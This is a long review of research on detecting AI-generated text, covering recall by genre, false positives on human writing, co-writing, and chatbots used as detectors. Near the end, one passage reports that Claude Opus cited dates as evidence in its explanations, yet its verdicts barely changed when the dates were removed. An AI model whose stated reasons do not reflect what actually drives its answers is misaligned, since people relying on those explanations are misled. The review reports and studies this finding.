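Machine-generated recipes need not be hard to detect if the detector has trained on recipes. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on RAID in which entrants could train on all eight genres. Across 23 entries and four older detectors, average recall at a 5% false-positive rate was highest for recipes.

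That first place depends on four weak entries, which caught 88% to 99% of machine-generated recipes but only 30% to 47% of machine text overall. Without them, recipes fall to the middle:

| Genre | Average recall, all 27 detectors | Without the four entries |
|---|---|---|
| News | 71% | 81% |
| Scientific abstracts | 75% | 80% |
| Books | 72% | 79% |
| Recipes | 79% | 76% |
| Wikipedia | 67% | 75% |
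| Reviews | 68% | 75% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 73% |
| Poetry | 58% | 65% |

Machine-generated text is hardest to detect in poetry. GLTR, which counts how many words a language model ranks as likely, caught 18% of machine-generated poems but at least 60% of the machine text in every other genre. Binoculars caught 80% of the poems, perhaps because it adjusts for how unpredictable the text would be whoever wrote it. Genre barely affected the best of the trained detectors. Pangram's recall ranged from 98.5% on Reddit posts to 99.9% on recipes.

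These figures understate the effect of genre in ordinary use, because the organisers set a separate threshold for each genre.

### Bullets, headings and traces of preparation

Readers often take layout as a sign of AI. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) reports bulleted lists, headings and excessive sectioning among the reasons it collected. Russell and colleagues include bullet points that each start with a bold label and a colon in their list of clues. Many benchmarks strip such formatting, as MAGE did with line breaks, so their results provide little evidence of how much it helps a classifier.

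*SV-Detect* (2026) compares its detector, which uses a language model's internal activations, with a logistic regression on surface features such as bold type, headers, lists, dashes, curly quotation marks, stock phrases and casual words. The detector's AUROC was 9 to 12 points higher than the regression's on one benchmark and 13 to 24 points higher on another. The surface features alone still helped identify machine-generated text, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that came from layout and how much from wording.

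How often a formatting mark appears can also depend on the prompt. In *CrisisFake*, long dashes appeared in 21.3% of the machine-generated posts written with an emotional framing and 0.3% of those written without one. They appeared in 0.8% of the matching human posts, so a long dash would suggest machine authorship with the emotional framing and weakly suggest human authorship without it.

Other marks come from cleaning the dataset. In the same benchmark, the researchers removed user names from the machine-generated posts, which left a stray retweet symbol in 10.8% of them and in none of the human posts. A classifier could learn to label posts with the symbol as machine-generated, even though the symbol is there only because of the cleaning.

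In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) found the same problem in a collection of 1,882 Russian documents. In a typical test, a document's source alone was enough to separate human from machine text perfectly. Kirichenko also removed emphasis marks before the software prepared the documents. The words stayed the same, but the software divided headings from prose at a different point, and a confident "machine" verdict became "human" for every model to which the check applied.

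The wording of the instructions can also change a text's score. Kirichenko had the same models write on the same tasks and varied only how the task was worded. Three of the four scoring methods then rated the texts as less machine-like, while the fourth, a language model acting as judge, rated them as more machine-like. Machines wrote all the texts, so at least some of these scores depended on something other than authorship.

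### Does the order of ideas add to the evidence from wording?

Some detectors use rhetorical structure theory to analyze how the parts of a text relate to each other. The theory divides a text into clauses or phrases and joins them into a tree. In "The café closed because the rent rose, although customers had protested," the first two clauses form a cause relation, and the third contrasts with that pair. Larger branches connect sentences and paragraphs in the same way.

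In *Threads of Subtlety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a program to draw these trees and count small recurring patterns called motifs. One possible motif is a contrast that contains a cause, as in the example. They kept 207 of the 3,055 motifs and added their frequencies to Longformer, the transformer for long texts that MAGE also used. The scores are F1.

| Test texts | Motifs alone | Longformer alone | Longformer with motifs |
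|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MAGE, familiar text | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MAGE, unfamiliar text | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Motifs alone are poor evidence, but they can still help if they correctly classify some texts whose wording is misleading. The gain was largest on unfamiliar text, although an F1 score can't show why. Longformer's main error on MAGE's new sources was a badly placed threshold, so the motifs may have improved the ranking of texts or only shifted their scores to fit the threshold better.

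*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used structure to work out who drafted a text and who edited it, a task for which structure should be more useful. A model that polishes a person's draft changes the wording but mostly keeps the order of the argument. On HART, the mix of rhetorical relations in polished texts had a similarity of 0.92 to that of the human originals, compared with 0.84 for fully machine-generated versions.

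The RACE detector uses RoBERTa to represent each clause as a vector, then passes information along the branches of the tree, with different weights for different relations. It classifies the text using the vector at the root. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detectors recognised at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Kind of text | RoBERTa | Longformer with motifs | RACE | RACE without relation labels |
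|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Human, polished by a model | 68% | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Fully machine-generated | 63% | 67% | 74% | 65% |

For polished text, the relation labels account for about 5 of the 16 points RACE gained over RoBERTa. An extra training objective that groups texts of the same kind contributed about as much. For fully machine-generated text, the version without labels varied by about nine points between training runs, so it is unclear how much the labels help there.

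Structure also helped less in some genres than in others. When Li and colleagues tested detectors on a genre left out of training, RACE's average recall was 76% on scientific abstracts, compared with 59% for the best earlier detector that used discourse, and 60% on essays, compared with 48%. On creative writing, average recall was similar, at 31% for RACE and 32% for the earlier detector.

The relations are not stable signs of authorship. Both studies found more elaboration, where one statement adds detail to another, in machine text. But time relations were more common in human text on HART and more common in machine text in the long stories Kim and colleagues tested.

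### One essay, several correct answers

RoFT passages have at most one boundary between human and machine text, but real co-writing has many more. Dycke and colleagues recorded 99 people writing essays and scientific texts, with and without help from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The 362 texts they kept averaged 459 words and 23 switches between human and machine wording, or about one switch every 20 words.

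When authorship changes every few sentences, a detector has little text from each author to judge. Kirichenko describes an earlier study of 1,445 co-written texts in which passages by one author averaged three sentences or fewer in almost half of the texts. The best system's agreement with the true labels was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It also becomes unclear what the right answer is. Suppose an essay has 20 sentences of equal length. The writer composed eight alone, asked a model to polish four, and had it write eight from scratch. A detector flags exactly the 12 sentences with the model's wording and therefore calls the essay machine-generated. Its score depends on the definition:

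| What counts as AI text | Correct labels | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least 50% machine wording | The essay is AI | Correct |
| A document with at least 70% machine wording | The essay is human | Wrong |
| Any sentence with mostly machine wording | 12 AI, 8 human | F1 of 1, no false positives |
| Any such sentence, unless the writer asked only for polishing | 8 AI, 12 human | F1 of 0.80, 33% false positives |

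Dycke and colleagues scored ten detectors on their texts under six definitions of AI text. The last definition in the table above is the one based on intent. A content definition counts a model's sentence as AI only if it answers the assignment or contributes a key idea. A membership definition counts a phrase as human, whoever wrote it, if its word pairs occur in the study's human-only texts.

The two commercial detectors did best under the simpler definitions. Each cell gives the F1 and the false-positive rate.

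| Definition | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Document, at least 50% machine wording | 0.93, 16% | 0.91, 12% |
| Sentence | 0.85, 34% | 0.87, 18% |
| Membership | 0.74, 42% | 0.73, 37% |
| Content | 0.44, 56% | 0.45, 50% |
| Intent | 0.25, 60% | 0.26, 54% |

Pangram's 16% false positive rate in the first row was measured partly on co-written texts. The scores imply that about 148 texts counted as human, of which 95 had no machine wording. The other 53 or so were co-written texts in which the model contributed less than half, and a "mixed" verdict on these counted as a false positive. All 23 of Pangram's false positives could have come from the co-written texts, so the 16% doesn't mean that Pangram flagged one in six unaided writers.

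Pangram's false-positive rate doubled when the evaluation scored individual sentences. Pangram marks stretches of text as AI-generated, and the evaluation gave every sentence in a stretch the same label, so a human-written sentence between two machine-written ones would count as a false positive.

Dycke and colleagues conclude that detection gets harder as the unit of text gets smaller, and the commercial detectors' results support this. The median score across all detectors also fell, from 0.74 for documents to 0.69 for sentences and 0.61 for passages between boundaries, but this drop doesn't support their conclusion. Most of the open detectors again flagged nearly everything, so the median mostly reflects the share of text labelled AI. A detector that flagged everything would get these scores if that share were 59%, 52% and 44%, respectively.

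The low scores for intent and content are also hard to interpret. One open detector, ADAL, flagged 99.9% of the permitted sentences and had an F1 of 0.57 under the intent definition. This combination is possible only if at least 40% of the sentences were forbidden. With that share, Pangram's F1 of 0.25 would mean that it caught at most 27% of the forbidden sentences. But all the forbidden sentences are machine-written, and Pangram's sentence-level scores imply that it caught about 96% of machine-written sentences. The commercial and open detectors were therefore probably not scored on the same sentences or labels.

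A detector that identified every machine-written sentence would still have false positives under the intent definition, because it would also flag sentences the model had polished. A school that allows polishing but forbids ghostwriting needs to know what the student asked the model to do, and the finished text doesn't contain the request.

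## How often is real human writing wrongly flagged?

Recent commercial detectors wrongly flag from about one in 10,000 to nearly three in 100 human texts written before ChatGPT, depending on the kind of text and whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a flag. Free detectors usually make more of these errors, and some flag most human texts.

Old text is the best material for measuring false positives. Hardly anyone used a language model to write a web page in 2019 or an application essay in 2020, so practically every flag is an error. Detectors may still wrongly flag old text less often than new human writing, since developers may have trained them on similar old texts as examples of human writing. People may also write differently now that they read so much machine-generated text.

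### Web pages from before 2022

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, from October 2026, covers 5.1 million pages that the public web archive Common Crawl captured between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram with thresholds meant to give a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the share of English-only pages from before 2022 that each detector flagged.

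| Pages from before 2022 | Number of pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 1,336,683 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 270,147 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 338,865 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 727,671 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| .com sites | 829,996 | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org sites | 198,951 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov sites | 19,931 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
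| .edu sites | 15,849 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Most prominent sites | 247,784 | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least prominent sites | 180,196 | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Binoculars made most of its errors on short pages, as expected from the effect of length on its scores. Open Pangram did worst on long pages and on the most prominent sites, such as Yahoo and WordPress.org. Prominence here means how many important sites link to a site. The sample deliberately contains a far larger share of pages from prominent sites than the web does. Weighting each level of prominence by its real share of web pages would lower open Pangram's overall false-positive rate from 4.5% to about 3%.

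False positives were much more common on pages that combine English with another language. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of them and Binoculars flagged 2.8%. These mixed-language pages make up about a quarter of the old pages that both detectors scored, but about two-thirds of open Pangram's false positives.

Pangram 4, the current commercial version, did far better. The team ran it on a random sample of 20,100 old pages and counted "mixed" verdicts as flags. It flagged two pages, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.04%. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 pages in the same sample, but neither of those two.

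### What it means when two detectors agree

Open Pangram and Binoculars rarely made the same mistake. Across 1.77 million old pages, including the bilingual ones, open Pangram flagged about 10% and Binoculars about 3%. Both flagged 5,278 of the same pages (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

Someone who acted only when both detectors flagged a text would therefore make very few false accusations on such pages, but would also miss more machine-generated text. In a sample from RAID, each detector caught about 72% of the machine-generated texts, but only 58% were flagged by both. Of the essays that people had written together with a model, 34% were flagged by both.

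The two detectors' errors may have been independent because one is a trained classifier and the other compares perplexities. Two detectors of the same kind could make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

### Correcting an estimate for false positives

Suppose a share θ of web pages is machine-generated, and the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. The share *q* that it flags is then

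$$q = \theta r + (1-\theta)f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If a detector with 72% recall and a 4.5% false-positive rate flags 20% of pages, the estimated share of machine-generated pages is 23%, because the detector misses more machine-generated pages than it wrongly flags human ones. On bilingual pages, the false-positive rate is 28.5%, so if a detector with the same recall flags 35% of them, the estimated share is only 15%.

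*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applies the same idea in a more elaborate statistical model:

1. It sorts pages by language, length, site prominence and type of web address.
2. It estimates a false-positive rate for each combination from the old pages.
3. It takes recall from collections of texts known to be machine-generated or AI-edited.
4. It allows both rates to change once after 2021, and carries the uncertainty about them into the result.
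5. It weights each combination by the number of such pages on the web.

The team estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained machine-generated or AI-edited text, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

Recall is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be machine-generated. For languages other than English, the model uses a recall of 36%, measured on text from 2023-era generators. If open Pangram now catches more or less than that, the estimate for pages in those languages is wrong, and nobody could tell from the data alone.

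Binoculars, the second detector, also adds less than the design suggests because, according to the fitted model, it flags machine-generated web pages about as often as human ones. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on open Pangram, and requiring both detectors to agree might miss far more machine-generated text on real web pages than on RAID.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

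*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, from September 2026, provides a test closer to situations where people face accusations. Isley, Gaebler and Goel analysed 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. Each included at least five essays, mostly 250 to 500 words long. OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline, so the team treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written.

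Each cell below gives the share of essays wrongly flagged, followed by the share of applicants with at least one such essay.

| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1%, 0.7% | 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.3%, 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 6.4% | 1.0%, 4.7% | 1.6%, 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0%, 0.2% | 0.1%, 0.4% | 0.1%, 0.5% |
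| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4%, 6.3% | 1.6%, 7.2% | 2.8%, 11.9% |

An admissions office that acted only on a clear "AI" verdict from Pangram would have wrongly suspected at most one applicant in 200. If it had also acted on "mixed" verdicts, it would have wrongly suspected one in eight in 2022. These results come from Pangram 3.1, so they don't show whether version 4 would also do worse on essays than it did on web pages.

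The higher rates in 2022 may include some correct flags, because a few applicants could have used ChatGPT on the last day, or an earlier writing tool built on a language model. The figures for 2020 and 2021 are more reliable estimates of how often human writing is wrongly flagged.

Most of Pangram's errors were isolated rather than concentrated in a small group of applicants whose every essay looked machine-written. In the bottom right cell, the share of applicants affected is more than four times the share of essays flagged, and the affected applicants had only about 1.2 flagged essays each. If a few applicants had written all the misjudged essays, the two shares would be close.

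Some errors may come from text the applicant did not write. Before the main analysis, the team removed page headers, essay questions and leftover formatting codes from the files. This changed the label of 1,015 essays from all years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. The same essay can therefore get a different label depending on whether someone uploads the whole file or pastes in only the essay.

### Writers whose first language is not English

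The best-known evidence of unequal treatment comes from the 2023 paper *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, a test of English. According to Schnell, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

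If the seven detectors had made independent errors, they would have unanimously flagged about three essays at most. They evidently shared a weakness, so checking an essay with a second detector would have done little to protect an accused student. The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language use fewer different words and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. Consistent with this, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6% after a language model helped revise the essays.

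Schnell warns that these results may not apply to current detectors, and later tests are more reassuring. Turnitin, testing its own product, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Isley and colleagues, who are independent of the detector companies, found no evidence that international applicants or people who took a language test were wrongly flagged more often.

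But their result can't rule out a moderate difference. The reported margins of error imply that roughly 3,700 people applied before ChatGPT, of whom GPTZero wrongly flagged about 30 under its strictest label, too few to compare groups precisely. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than many students.

At least one open detector still seems to flag weaker English more often. Park and colleagues compared documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing, and separately examined 57,207 documents that needed heavy editing. The classifier trained on MAGE flagged 25.3% of the originals in this group, compared with 19.2% of originals overall. After editing, it flagged 9.4% of the group. Fast-DetectGPT, by contrast, flagged about 25% of originals both in this group and overall.

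### Why 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%

On the 104,752 documents from before ChatGPT, Park and colleagues found false-positive rates from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for log-rank. Both extremes depend heavily on where the team set the threshold, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of detector alone.

Most of the 13 detectors return a raw measurement, such as an average log-probability, instead of a probability of machine authorship. Park and colleagues converted each measurement to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged every document above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, 0.5 corresponds to an average log-probability of −5 per token, or a perplexity of 148. Ordinary prose is usually more predictable than that, so the detector flagged 99.8% of the documents. Janga and Zhan's threshold for 5% false positives on 200-token texts was about −2.77, or a perplexity of 16.

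The result for Binoculars is doubtful for a different reason. In the original method, a lower ratio indicates machine text, but the paper's conversion formula gives a higher machine score to a higher ratio. If the formula is correct as printed, the documents had an average ratio of about 0.905, close to the original threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars could have flagged a large share of them at its usual setting instead of none. Unless the team defined the ratio the other way round, the 0.0% is not evidence that Binoculars rarely flags human writing.

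The results for the three trained classifiers are easier to interpret, because these return a probability and 0.5 is a natural default threshold. MAGE's classifier flagged 16.7% of the documents, RADAR flagged 88.3%, and OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 flagged 93.1%. Someone who downloads a free classifier and trusts its default threshold can therefore wrongly flag nearly all the human writing they check, as also happened with the Kazakh passages. Park and colleagues did not test any commercial detectors.

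### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that readers and detectors mistake their writing for a machine's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions a professor who was accused of sending machine-written emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic. To test the claim, Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice.

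The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts in the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the team repeated the test with about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. After the team adjusted for features such as perplexity and sentence length, posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged.

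The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five more errors per 1,000 posts, and its cause is unclear. Perplexity was about the same in both groups, so more predictable wording can't explain it. Nobody verified who was autistic, and Chambers and Kelley rightly argue that mixing autistic and non-autistic writers in both groups would hide part of a real difference. But the forums also differ in topic, which could have produced the difference in errors.

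The researchers used OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2, so the study provides no evidence about current commercial products. Old detectors may still be in use under other names, though. When the researchers tried another free online tool on the same texts, its scores matched those of OpenAI's detector to two decimal places.

This detector also flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' documents, compared with under 2% on Reddit. It may flag formal prose by non-native writers far more often than personal stories. The detector's scores for "real" and "fake" could also have been swapped by mistake, which would turn 7% into 93%.

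### Why a low average does not protect every writer

A detector's average false-positive rate depends on whose writing is in the test. Suppose 2% of writers have a style that the detector flags 30% of the time, and it flags everyone else's texts 0.4% of the time. The average is

$$0.02 \times 30\% + 0.98 \times 0.4\% \approx 1\%$$

The company could truthfully advertise a 1% false-positive rate even if 60% of its false accusations fell on one writer in 50. Open Pangram's actual errors on bilingual web pages were concentrated in this way, but the errors on the admissions essays were spread over many applicants.

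The difference matters for an accusation against one person. The strength of a flag as evidence depends on the rate for writing like that person's, which we can call *f*ᵥᵥ:

$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{f_w}$$

Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written texts, and a teacher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a student's essay was machine-written. If the detector also flags 0.4% of human-written texts in the student's style, a flag raises that chance to 96%. If it flags 30% of them, a flag raises the chance only to 25%. The teacher can't tell which rate applies from the flag or from the detector's average false positive rate.

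The teacher could run the detector on essays that the student wrote by hand in class. If it flags several of them, the new flag is weak evidence of machine writing. If it flags none, the detector may still be unreliable for this student, because ten essays without a flag are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%. A second flagged essay from the same student adds less evidence than it seems to if a consistent feature of the student's style caused both flags.

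### The case for using detectors

A high-confidence AI label from a good commercial detector can be strong evidence where AI use is common. GPTZero gave 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays such a label. If its false-positive rate was still at most 0.3%, at most about 1% of those flags were wrong. That share would be much higher in a setting where hardly anyone uses AI.

Readers without a detector also wrongly suspect human writers, and they are less accurate than GPTZero. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, and about a third of the essays they suspected had the GPTZero label "human". The comparison favours GPTZero because its labels served as the truth, but its low error rate on the older essays makes those labels a reasonable standard.

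The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the team adjusted for the essay's measured quality and GPTZero's label. An applicant whose natural style sounds like a machine can therefore get a lower rating without any detector result, formal accusation or chance to reply. A detector with few false positives could clear some of these applicants.

### The case against using them

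A person who did not use AI has few ways to contest a flag. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say editors' detectors wrongly flagged their work and who don't know what triggered the result. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's writer denies using AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that the review had not concluded by the time the study was published.

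Such accusations may also affect some groups more than others. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of US teenagers reported that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The figures are self-reported, and the accusations could have come from a teacher's suspicion rather than a detector.

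Another objection is that even a detector that never misidentified the source of the wording could not tell whether a writer had done the intellectual work. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers. One has a model construct an argument and accepts it without examining it. The other develops and tests the same argument in a long exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and get identical text, though only the second researcher did the intellectual work.

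The same difficulty arises in everyday cases where writers are allowed to edit with AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after a model had refined them, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Moving Pangram's threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 hardly changed its results. Where a journal allows such editing, even a correct flag could lead to a false accusation of misconduct. Pangram also flagged about 15% of the unrefined abstracts, but these date from 2023 to 2025, so some of their authors may have used AI.

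The arguments for using detectors are strongest for estimating the overall share of machine-generated text and for choosing which texts to examine more closely, where someone can correct an error later. They are much weaker for punishing a person on the basis of a score. Las Vergnas notes that Turnitin warns against using its AI report as the sole basis for a decision against a student. He suggests looking at drafts, sources, records of exchanges with the model and the writer's account of their decisions. These records can show how someone worked on a text, though they are incomplete, and a school that demanded all of them would be monitoring its students closely.

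## Does detection get harder as generators improve?

Many researchers expected better language models to make detection impossible. A language model learns to write by predicting human text, so nobody could tell a perfect model's text from a person's. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem that limits how well any detector can work, and estimated that more advanced models were already closer to human writing than earlier ones. The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) repeated their conclusion that even the best possible detector would lose much of its power as models improved. Early results also supported this expectation. Larger versions of Grover were harder to detect than smaller ones, and readers recognised GPT-2's text more often than GPT-3's.

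The best detectors have nevertheless become more accurate. In tests published in December 2026, they caught about 97% of fully machine-generated texts and flagged almost no human ones. The theorem still holds, but it implies that detection is hard only when models write very much like people, which they don't do by default.

### Commercial detectors and older free ones

In 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero, and a free RoBERTa-base classifier. They used 1,992 passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. The machine-generated passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were among the strongest models at the time.

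Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to maximise its recall minus its false-positive rate, then tried other thresholds to see how much the choice mattered. On medium and long passages, Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, whichever model had written the text. It made slightly more errors on short passages but still did well on those under 50 words, where Originality.ai and GPTZero became unreliable. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more machine text. RoBERTa did so badly that Jabarian and Imas consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

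A detector that makes almost no errors in a sample of this size could still make a noticeable number in everyday use. Even if all 1,992 passages had been human and Pangram had flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 0.15%.

Detectors lose accuracy if nobody updates them. Su and colleagues ran OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector on human texts and on texts by eight later models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5. With the single threshold that worked best across these texts, the smaller version of the detector classified 59.6% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 81.8% when each type of text had its own best threshold, so much of the loss came from using one threshold for every type.

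A commercial detector can also miss text from new generators until its maker updates it. The model card for Pangram 3.3 lists higher recall on Claude 4.7 and on GPT-5.4 and later models among the improvements over version 3.2.

The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for the next version. These numbers can't all describe the same scores on the same texts, because a detector with those two error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.9965. The AUROC may come from a harder set of texts.

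Outside tests confirm the low false-positive rate, but recall depends on the language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of machine-generated texts in languages other than English. These texts came from generators dating from around 2023, so text from older generators isn't always easy to detect. Las Vergnas notes that the model card for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists from the detector's intended use.

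### Asking a general-purpose model

In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story it had published. Chatbots had a poor record of detecting AI text at the time. Su and colleagues found GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other large models at least 20 percentage points less accurate than the team's own small detector, which was right 95.3% of the time.

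Desai and colleagues got much better results with newer models. They tested 72 models from 13 developers, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. Ten of these models also labelled the full collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and web pages.

The models received one document at a time, with no search tools or sample texts for comparison. The instructions asked them to do the following:

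1. List notable features of the document, with a quotation for each, and say whether it pointed to a person or a model.
2. Weigh these features and name the decisive ones.
3. Estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of the wording came from a model, and do the same for the ideas.

An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as "AI". The collection contained 11,689 human texts, 16,149 fully machine-generated texts and 8,539 texts in which a model had written, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. It also contained 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas.

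Accuracy on wording, averaged over these four groups, rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Some early models almost always gave the same answer. Llama 3.1 70B classified 30.5% of the 860 documents correctly, and labeling every document human would have scored 32.4%.

The average gives each group equal weight, so the 50 stories written from a model's ideas count as much as the hundreds of documents in each of the other groups. Misjudging one of those stories changes the average by half a percentage point, so small differences between the leading models are unreliable.

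In the results for the full collection, the first three columns give the share of texts whose wording each detector labelled correctly. The last column gives the false-positive rate on a cleaned set of 9,687 human-written English texts. ProseLens is a trained detector from the same research group.

| Detector | Human | Fully machine-generated | AI-edited | False positives, clean English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
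| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |
| ProseLens | 99.9% | 93.9% | 45.7% | 0.03% |

Pangram wrongly flagged no human text in this set, but its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 0.03%, so this test doesn't show whether Pangram or Gemini wrongly flags human text less often.

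These very low rates also depend on which human texts the team counted. It left out 2,002 documents, including all those not in English, because machine translation may have produced some of them. The table implies that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 5% of the excluded documents and Pangram fewer than 1%. Either some of those documents contain machine text, or Sol makes more mistakes on documents like these. In an earlier trial with the same instructions, Sol had a 3.3% false-positive rate on about 5,500 documents from 13 of the datasets.

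Sol's accuracy on prose was 88.3% with a bare question and 89.8% with the full instructions, so better instructions probably don't explain why Desai and colleagues got better results than Su and colleagues. Newer models explain part of the gap, but GPT-5.2 was in both studies. It correctly labelled the wording of 82% of the 860 documents in Desai and colleagues' study, compared with 75% at most in the earlier study, so the earlier texts were probably harder for it.

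Prompting can also be cheaper than using a dedicated detector. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents costs $27 by prompting Sol and $376 with Pangram. Freely downloadable models are less accurate, and the best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, averaged 83% on wording.

Some of the authors have a stake in these results. Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which gave the project free credits, and Jenna Russell co-wrote Pangram 4's technical report. John Wieting works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The finding that general-purpose models match Pangram hardly favours the company, but a replication by people unconnected to either company would be more convincing.

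### Tests on newly published text

The 24 datasets are public, so some of the documents could have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training data ended. People wrote 100 of them, half based on a model's ideas. The two models wrote the other 100, half from scratch and half based on human stories.

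Opus labelled the wording of 98.7% of the stories correctly and Sol 96.5%, compared with 99.2% and 98.1% on the fiction in the full collection. Memorised texts can't explain such high scores. The test also shows that detectors can recognise stories by two of the strongest generators of late 2026. Both models did better on Sol's stories than on Opus's, so neither had an advantage on its own writing.

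Results on real news are harder to interpret. The team collected 1,000 US news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. Pangram labelled 188 of them AI and 812 human. The table shows how often four other models flagged the articles in each group.

| Detector | Flagged, of those Pangram labelled AI | Flagged, of those Pangram labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.2% | 1.8% |
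| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 20.6% |

Gemini and Pangram had nearly the same error rates on the benchmarks, but on real news they disagreed about 41 of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled AI. Nobody knows whether AI wrote these articles. If Pangram is right about all 188, Gemini's recall fell from 97% on the benchmarks to 78% on real news. If Gemini is right, 41 of Pangram's labels are false positives. Journalists may also have used models to edit or draft only parts of an article, and the two detectors may have different thresholds for labelling such articles AI.

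In a third check, Desai and colleagues tested whether the models relied on dates. Opus used a date as evidence that the text was older than language models in 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, and a detector that relied on such clues would fail on new text. The team changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents. At most four verdicts on wording changed for each of Opus, Sol and Gemini, about as many as when the team ran the same text twice.

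This result is also a warning about the explanations. Opus cited dates as evidence, but removing the evidence hardly ever changed its verdict.

### Why AI-edited text remains hardest

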